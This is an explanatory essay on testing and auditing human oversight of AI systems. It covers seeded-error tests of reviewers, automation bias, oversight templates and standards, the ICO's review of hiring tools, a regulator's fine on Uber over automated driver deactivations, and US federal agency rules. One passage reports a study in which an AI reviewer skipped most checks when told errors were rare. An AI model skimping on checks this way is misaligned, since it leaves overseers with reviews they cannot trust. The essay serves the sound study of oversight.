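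Seeded errors should be about as rare as real ones, so a more accurate system takes longer to test. If the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a test with 50 seeded errors needs about 1,000 cases. If it is wrong in 1 per cent, the test needs about 5,000. A caseworker who reviews 30 cases a day would take more than half a working year to review 5,000, though a team of ten could finish in 17 days. Adding seeded errors to live work at the real rate also doubles the number of errors reviewers see.

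Testing oversight should not affect any claimant, patient or applicant. AESIA suggests that the provider build a "forced error" mode into the system, which produces wrong outputs on purpose, and that the deployer use it before launch and in training. In one of its examples, the system proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it as wrong and give the correct dose. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in a live system could lead to a real one.

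A test environment is the safest arrangement, but people in it know they are being tested. Airport security uses a more realistic method called threat image projection, in which software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener responds or lets the bag pass, the machine displays a message that it was a test.

To test live reviews in this way, an agency could put copies of closed claims, with new names and dates, into the ordinary queue. It should never alter an open claim. The software has to block any payment or letter from a copy, and someone outside the review team should keep a list of the copies and remove them from the queue at the end of each day. If the agency can't guarantee this, it should stick to a test environment.

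Live seeding also takes less reviewer time than a separate test environment. At 12 minutes a case, reviewing 50 extra files takes ten hours. The same test in a separate environment takes 200 hours, because all 1,000 cases are extra work. Either way, experts have to prepare the errors and agree on the right answers.

Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. They should get the results afterwards, and their pay should not depend on the hit rate alone, or they will learn to override too much. The ICO lists a related exercise, "mystery shopping", as an option. In it, an organisation gives a reviewer misleading information when she disagrees with the AI, presumably to see whether she sticks to her view.

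The organisation needs to repeat the test after updates and changes to settings. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) measured how well people could spot false matches. They did worse when the software was set to a higher false match rate. At the highest rates, both their ability to tell true matches from false ones (sensitivity) and their readiness to call a pair a match (criterion) differed between two of the algorithms. A reviewer's score therefore depends on the system as well as the reviewer, and the organisation can't assume that it will carry over to the next version.

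### What seeded errors miss

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment published in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for a tool in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. A test with an error in every second case would therefore make reviewers look much better than they are. For a catastrophic error that occurs once in 10,000 cases, testing at the real rate is impractical, so any measured detection rate is probably too high.

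An AI reviewer showed a similar pattern in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). It checked drafts for a single wrong figure, such as a number with two digits transposed or one taken from another company. When it was told, truthfully, that 2 per cent of drafts had an error, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of cases. It caught every seeded error when it made enough checks, so it missed errors because it had not checked enough. The study does not show that people behave the same way. An employer could find out by logging whether managers open the recording before accepting a score. The log would also help the employer choose a remedy, because a manager who never listens needs a different one from a manager who listens but misses the problem.

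Staff can also learn to recognise tests, for example because a copied claim mentions an office that closed last year or because seeded errors always arrive on a Monday. The agency can check for this by comparing the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch with the share of real errors they catch, using the random sample of accepted outputs and the rechecked overrides. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the seeded errors but only 40 per cent of the real ones, either the seeded errors are too easy or reviewers can tell which cases are tests.

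Fairness is harder to test because people may not agree on which outputs are wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that a tester has to choose a standard of fairness before counting hits. One workable standard is that two applications should get the same decision if they differ only in the applicant's first language. The employer could give such pairs to different managers and compare their decisions, without needing to know whether either applicant deserved an interview. But this test covers only one meaning of fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum ask whether a monitoring tool has succeeded if it detects only one type of violation, and the same question applies to a reviewer.

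A hiring manager also has no individual error to catch if a system slightly favours one group among equally good candidates. In that case, the test should target the technician who monitors the group figures. Testers could simulate a gradual fall in non-native speakers' scores on a copy of her dashboard, then record how many days she takes to report it and whether anyone stops the scoring module.

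### The Dagstuhl template and its hiring example

An employer has to know who is supposed to catch what before it can design these tests. The Dagstuhl group's documentation template is useful for this. Gaube and colleagues divide it into three parts:

- **The task:** what the AI system is for, how it can fail, who works with it and which rules they follow.
- **The oversight:** its goals, the tools that support it, the people responsible and how they report to each other. Users fill this in separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.
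- **The process:** how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene.

Organisations can leave out layers that don't apply to them, and the group describes its prompts as examples to adapt. The table below contains part of the group's entry for the video-interview system, with a measurement an employer could add to each row.

| Part of the template | Hiring example | Measurement to add |
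|---|---|---|
| Goals | Check whether the score is adequate for each applicant, and whether the system works properly and fairly for groups | Wrong decisions with and without the manager's review |
| Tools | Warnings about audio quality and transcription errors, and a dashboard for group results | Share of garbled transcripts that trigger a warning |
| People | A hiring manager, a technician and compliance officers, each with relevant training | Hit rate and false-alarm rate for managers, and detection time for the technician |
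| Reporting | Each layer tells the others about problems | Days from the first report to a decision |
| Decisions | Overseers follow their training, duties and discretion | The figure at which the technician must stop the system |
| Intervention | The manager ignores the score, or the technician or compliance officers stop the module | Time from a seeded fault to a stop |

The third column is necessary because the hiring example has hardly any numbers in it. The template has an entry where users can list measurable outcomes of oversight, "such as reduced error rates", but the example leaves it out. The technician is supposed to watch for benchmarks that are "critically out of bounds", but the example doesn't define the bounds. It also identifies the most likely way for oversight to fail, that managers have too many applicants and too little time, but includes no way to detect this. The group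 deliberately left its examples uneven, so these gaps are not a flaw in the template. But an employer that filled it in this way would know who does what and still be unable to tell whether the oversight works.

The framework behind the template is also helpful after a disappointing test. It lists conditions for successful monitoring and intervention, which an employer can go through in order. Suppose a manager accepted a score based on a garbled transcript:

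- **Availability:** did the warning tool show her the error rate?
- **Detection:** if it did, did she notice the warning?
- **Interpretation:** did she know that one wrong word in three was too many to trust the score?
- **Capability:** was she allowed to set the score aside, and did she know how?
- **Feasibility:** did she have time to listen to the recording instead?

More training might help with interpretation, but it would not help a manager who never received the warning or had no time to act on it.

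### What the standards require

Langer, Lazar and Baum expected new standards to fuel the debate about how to test for compliance. The main international one, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is a draft that covers human control and monitoring of AI systems in organisations of all types. The German public enquiry on it closed in February 2026, according to DIN, Germany's standards body. There does not seem to be a final version yet. As its title indicates, the standard offers guidance, not a compulsory test.

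The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, could matter more because standards bodies are writing it to support the AI Act. If the European Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The German enquiry on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

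The draft's table of contents, published by DIN, lists a clause on awareness of automation bias and a separate one headed "Testing for automation bias". Other clauses deal with overload, reaction times and the independence of people who check biometric matches. These go further than asking whether overseers have attended a course. But the heading doesn't show whether a provider must test real overseers, how many errors they would have to catch, or who would repeat the test at the deployer's workplace. The clause takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to contain a detailed method. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and the employer that decides how many applications a manager has to review may do neither.

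The guidance published so far allows empirical tests of reviewers but does not require them. AESIA says a system "may" include a forced error mode. Its list of documents to keep includes a manual that describes this mode, but not the results of using it, so a provider could complete the list without testing any reviewers. The ICO expects a test plan for human review, with a sample size, a target accuracy rate and a report to senior managers, but treats mystery shopping as optional.

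While the AI Act was still a draft, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for compulsory randomised trials of human oversight as part of the conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. It cited an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. It argued that if reviewers could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form. The final Act contains no such requirement. Trials for every high-risk system would be very expensive, and a small employer could not run one. But a provider that sells the same hiring tool to hundreds of employers could reasonably test it with a few dozen managers before launch.

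### Proving automation bias in law

Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, but requires only that providers enable overseers to remain aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find this duty difficult to enforce, and argue that its focus on providers neglects causes of the bias such as the system's design and the setting in which people use it. They also question whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of requiring awareness.

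Awareness of automation bias is hard to prove because it is a state of mind. A manager can explain the bias correctly in an interview and still follow a wrong score soon afterwards. Her error does not prove that she was biased. She may have read the application carefully and would have made the same mistake without the score, and nobody can rerun the decision to find out.

A controlled test can show that managers as a group are biased, but it only partly helps a rejected applicant prove that the score caused their rejection. Suppose, with invented figures, that managers reject 20 of 100 good applicants when they see no score, and 50 of 100 when they see a score that is wrongly low. Assuming the score never helped anyone, it caused about 30 of those 50 rejections, but no one can say which 30. For any one of the 50 rejected applicants, the chance that the score caused the rejection is 30/50,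 or 60 per cent. A court that asks what is more likely than not might accept that. But if managers who saw the low score had rejected 35 applicants instead of 50, the chance would be 15/35, or 43 per cent, and all 35 could lose their cases even though the score had caused 15 of the rejections.

A regulator can avoid this puzzle by judging the oversight arrangement rather than the individual decision. It can ask the provider or the employer how many wrong scores managers catch, and how much more often they reject good applicants when the score is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the European standards refer to the state of research on automation bias. Such a standard could require these figures, so that a training certificate would no longer be enough.

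## Independent audits, inspections and fines

When a regulator asks an employer how many wrong scores its managers catch, the employer produces the figure itself. It chooses the seeded errors and the managers who take the test, and it could run the test three times and report the best result. Even an accurate figure can mislead, as Epic's did when the company tested its sepsis model against its own definition of sepsis.

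Organisations usually give reassuring answers about their own oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. Yet when the ICO looked at how employers used hiring scores, it concluded that many were probably leaving decisions to the software. The two findings are compatible because the survey covers all kinds of AI, but the survey alone would not have revealed the problem in hiring.

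### What an outside examiner needs

Other industries have used outside examiners for decades. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 audit systems, from nursing-home inspections to safety tests of children's products, and reviewed research on what makes audits accurate.

The evidence is strongest on who pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the factory they were auditing did. The trial also assigned auditors to factories at random and rechecked some of their work, and these changes may explain part of the improvement. Other studies fit the result. Car owners pick lenient inspectors when they can choose, and emissions testers with more opportunity to sell other services pass more cars that should fail.

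Inspectors also go easier on companies they have inspected before, according to a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence that requiring companies to change auditors helps, because a new auditor has to learn the company's business from scratch.

Even an independent auditor can't find much without access. In all 13 systems, auditors can see information that outsiders can't, whereas AI auditors often see only what the company agrees to show. HireVue, which sells hiring assessments, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. Raji and colleagues report that the audit covered the documentation for a single assessment and included no independent test of HireVue's data or models. Companies often cite trade secrets as a reason to limit access, but this is a weak excuse, because the US standards agency NIST tests face recognition software through an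 interface that protects the companies' models.

To examine human oversight in the video-interview example, an auditor would need not only the model but also the log of scores and decisions, the recordings, and a chance to talk to hiring managers without their boss in the room. She should also choose which rejected applications to review, because an employer that picks the files is unlikely to pick the garbled ones. Advance notice can also distort what she finds. Patients at 205 English hospitals found the wards cleaner in periods when inspections took place.

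An auditor also needs the freedom to publish. HireVue released its audit through its own public relations channels and made readers sign a confidentiality agreement first. Raji and colleagues propose a public register with a summary of every audit. They also describe a compromise from US financial regulation, in which the body that inspects audit firms keeps certain defects private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to fix the defects quickly, but the public may never learn what they were.

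### Which audits have led to changes

Even an accurate published report achieves nothing if everyone ignores it. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies and the work of six other kinds of auditor to see what changes followed. Only some of the audits led to accountability. Raji is a co-author, so the two papers are not independent.

They rated journalists' audits as the most effective. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement that stopped Facebook using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements, and to the end of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants. Civil society groups often got results through the courts. In Idaho, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to support for people with developmental disabilities.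 The effects of academic audits were often unclear, and the effects of paid consultants' audits were mostly invisible because little of their work is public.

This ranking probably overstates the impact of journalists. Birhane and colleagues chose two of the most prominent outlets and counted impact generously, while a consultant who privately persuaded a client to drop a bad product would leave no public record. Credit is also hard to assign. They list the reversal of England's 2020 exam grades among the achievements of Foxglove, a non-profit legal group, but ministers were facing a national outcry at the time.

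More usefully, they found that effective audits tended to name a specific target and make a specific demand, and they conclude that this mattered more than whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company. Raji and colleagues put much more weight on independence, but the two papers measure different things. Independence helps an auditor find the truth, while a clear demand to someone with power makes action more likely. HireVue, for example, announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

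### Who checks what

The table compares four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What they check | What they can see | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment under the AI Act | The provider's own staff | Design, documents and quality procedures before sale | Everything the provider has, but little of the deployer's workplace | The provider |
| Paid third-party audit | A firm that the provider or deployer hires | Whatever the contract covers | What the client agrees to show | Often only the client, if it chooses to |
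| Inspection by a regulator | Public officials | Compliance with the law | Documents, staff and systems, by legal order if necessary | The organisation, which may face an order or a fine |
| Outside investigation | Journalists, researchers or campaigners | Usually a harm that people have reported | Public records, leaks, interviews and data they collect themselves | Nobody, until a court, a regulator or public pressure forces the issue |

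Under Article 43 of the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems for the uses listed in Annex III will assess their own compliance. Self-assessment applies to seven of the eight Annex III areas: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE mark.

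The eighth area is biometrics, such as remote face recognition. A provider can assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied recognised European standards or official specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside certifier that a national authority has approved. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the product's safety law, which often also involves a notified body.

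The provider of the video-interview system could therefore approve its own product. The Act's recitals justify this on the grounds that outside certifiers have limited experience with these risks, and describe it as suitable at least for an initial phase. Authorities can later demand the provider's documents and, in some cases, the source code. But the self-assessment takes place before any employer has used the system, so someone has to check the employer to find out whether a hiring manager has 12 minutes for each applicant or one.

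### The UK regulator's review of hiring tools

The ICO reviewed more than 30 employers, all of which took part voluntarily. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes this as "voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation". The review does not identify any employer or tool. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, it examined how organisations ran their processes but not what happened to candidates.

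Employers typically had hiring managers select candidates by hand from a dashboard of scores, and argued that this made the process human. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at candidates with low scores. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager's training tells her to review every score, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although she clicked on them herself. Unsuccessful candidates can therefore receive an automated decision even when a human chose the successful ones in the same hiring round.

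The volume of applications helps explain this. In another of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At five minutes each (an invented figure), reading them all would take 833 hours, or about 22 weeks of one person's full-time work. Employers buy these tools to avoid that work, and most of the time saved comes from not reading the applications that the tools reject.

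Outcome data was scarce too. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes one employer that maintained a red score did not necessarily rule anybody out. The employer did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to people with red scores, so it could not have backed up this claim. Other employers did better by reviewing bias monthly or trialling a tool before relying on it.

The ICO told employers either to make human involvement meaningful in every decision about every candidate, or to accept that the software decides and provide the legal safeguards. It also asked for clearer notices to candidates and better bias monitoring. It sent recommendations and a deadline for completing them to the employers that were probably automating decisions. Sixteen had already confirmed that they would act, according to the ICO's *Next steps*.

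Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more confident in their practices than most, so rubber-stamping may well be more common elsewhere. But the ICO wrote "many" and "most" without giving counts, so it is impossible to estimate how common it is. The sixteen confirmations are promises, and a follow-up would need to check, in a random sample of each employer's red candidates, whether anyone now reads their answers.

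The review also shows why checking the provider is not enough. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reported on audits of the companies that develop these tools. It noted that employers could use the scores to make decisions, although many providers had not designed or marketed their tools for that. Only the later review, which examined employers, found evidence that they were doing this.

Candidates can help regulators find such cases. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) reminds them of their right to challenge an automated decision. If the employer refuses to reconsider, candidates can complain. Complaints led to the largest fine so far over automated decisions about workers.

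### The fine on Uber

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of Uber drivers. The case went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which covered events between 2018 and 2022.

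The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some drivers' accounts when their ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. It says Uber has since stopped the violations.

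Uber disputes much of this and has appealed, so the fine is not final. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It said that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out suspensions over suspected fraud, so it understates how many people the case concerns.

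Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, well below the legal maximum of 4 per cent.

The authority found no human involvement at all, so its decision does not settle how good a human review has to be. The Amsterdam court came closer to answering that question in 2023, when it dismissed Uber's reviews as symbolic. A company that considered only the fine might hire someone to click "confirm" on every suspension, which would change very little for drivers.

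Drivers and campaigners noticed the problem, but they could not order Uber to open its records or pay a penalty. The regulator could, but it acted six years after the complaint and four years after the period it examined. The fine does not compensate the drivers, so PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that had helped them seek their data, is preparing a class action to get them compensation.

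### Rules for US federal agencies

A government can also write rules for its own use of AI and leave each agency to enforce them. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. National security systems are exempt.

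Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and ensure that people can oversee it and intervene. Where appropriate, people affected must have access to timely human review and appeal. These requirements cover most of the stages at which oversight can fail, not only the moment of decision.

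Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Limited pilots can also be exempt.

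Nearly all the evidence comes from the agencies themselves. The chief AI officer who grants the waivers is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, which is the kind of conflict of interest that Raji and colleagues warn about. The agency also decides which systems count as high-impact, so a short list of waivers could mean either that nearly every system complied or that the agency classified very few as high-impact. There seems to be no independent count of how many systems met the deadline, received a waiver or went out of use.

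OMB could make compliance easier to judge by having agencies publish, for each system, the test results, the number of appeals and the share that succeeded. Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within but do not report to programme managers, could then recheck a random sample. An agency that had only completed the forms would struggle to produce those figures.

### Cost, and the risk of another formality

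Audits can be very expensive. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that listed US companies spend an average of $2.2 million to comply with financial reporting rules introduced after the Enron scandal. A charity or a shop with 20 employees could not afford anything close to that to audit a hiring tool, and a rule requiring such an audit might only push these employers back to unrecorded human judgment.

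Large organisations would bear most of the burden of audits and inspections. According to the ICO, about 10 per cent of large UK firms reported using automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 1 per cent of small ones. For a small employer, the provider could pay into a common fund for a thorough audit of the product, so that the employer would need only a short local check. In that check, an outsider might sample 50 rejected applications, which is too few to measure the error rate precisely but enough to notice if nobody opens the low-scoring files.

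Regulators have limited budgets, and complaints can help them choose where to inspect. But Raji and colleagues note that people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods complain less about some city services. A regulator that relied only on complaints could therefore miss the people with the most to lose, so regulators should keep part of their budgets for random inspections.

An audit can easily become a formality, whatever it costs. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), citing Birhane and colleagues, warns of *audit-washing*, the use of an audit to appear accountable without being so. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties group's test method. Even if that was true, it did not address the legal objections to how the company had collected people's faces. A mandatory audit can leave similar gaps if it is narrow,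 as New York City's hiring law showed.

Stricter standards help only up to a point. Vague standards let clients shop around for a lenient auditor, but overly detailed ones may lead auditors to work through the list without using their judgment. Raji and colleagues also describe a study in which food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time on how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made inspections more consistent in a randomised trial.

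An accreditation body could test AI auditors in the same way, by sending two of them to the same employer without showing either the other's report. If one finds that managers read the low-scoring applications and the other finds that they don't, the employer's certificate depends on which auditor it gets.
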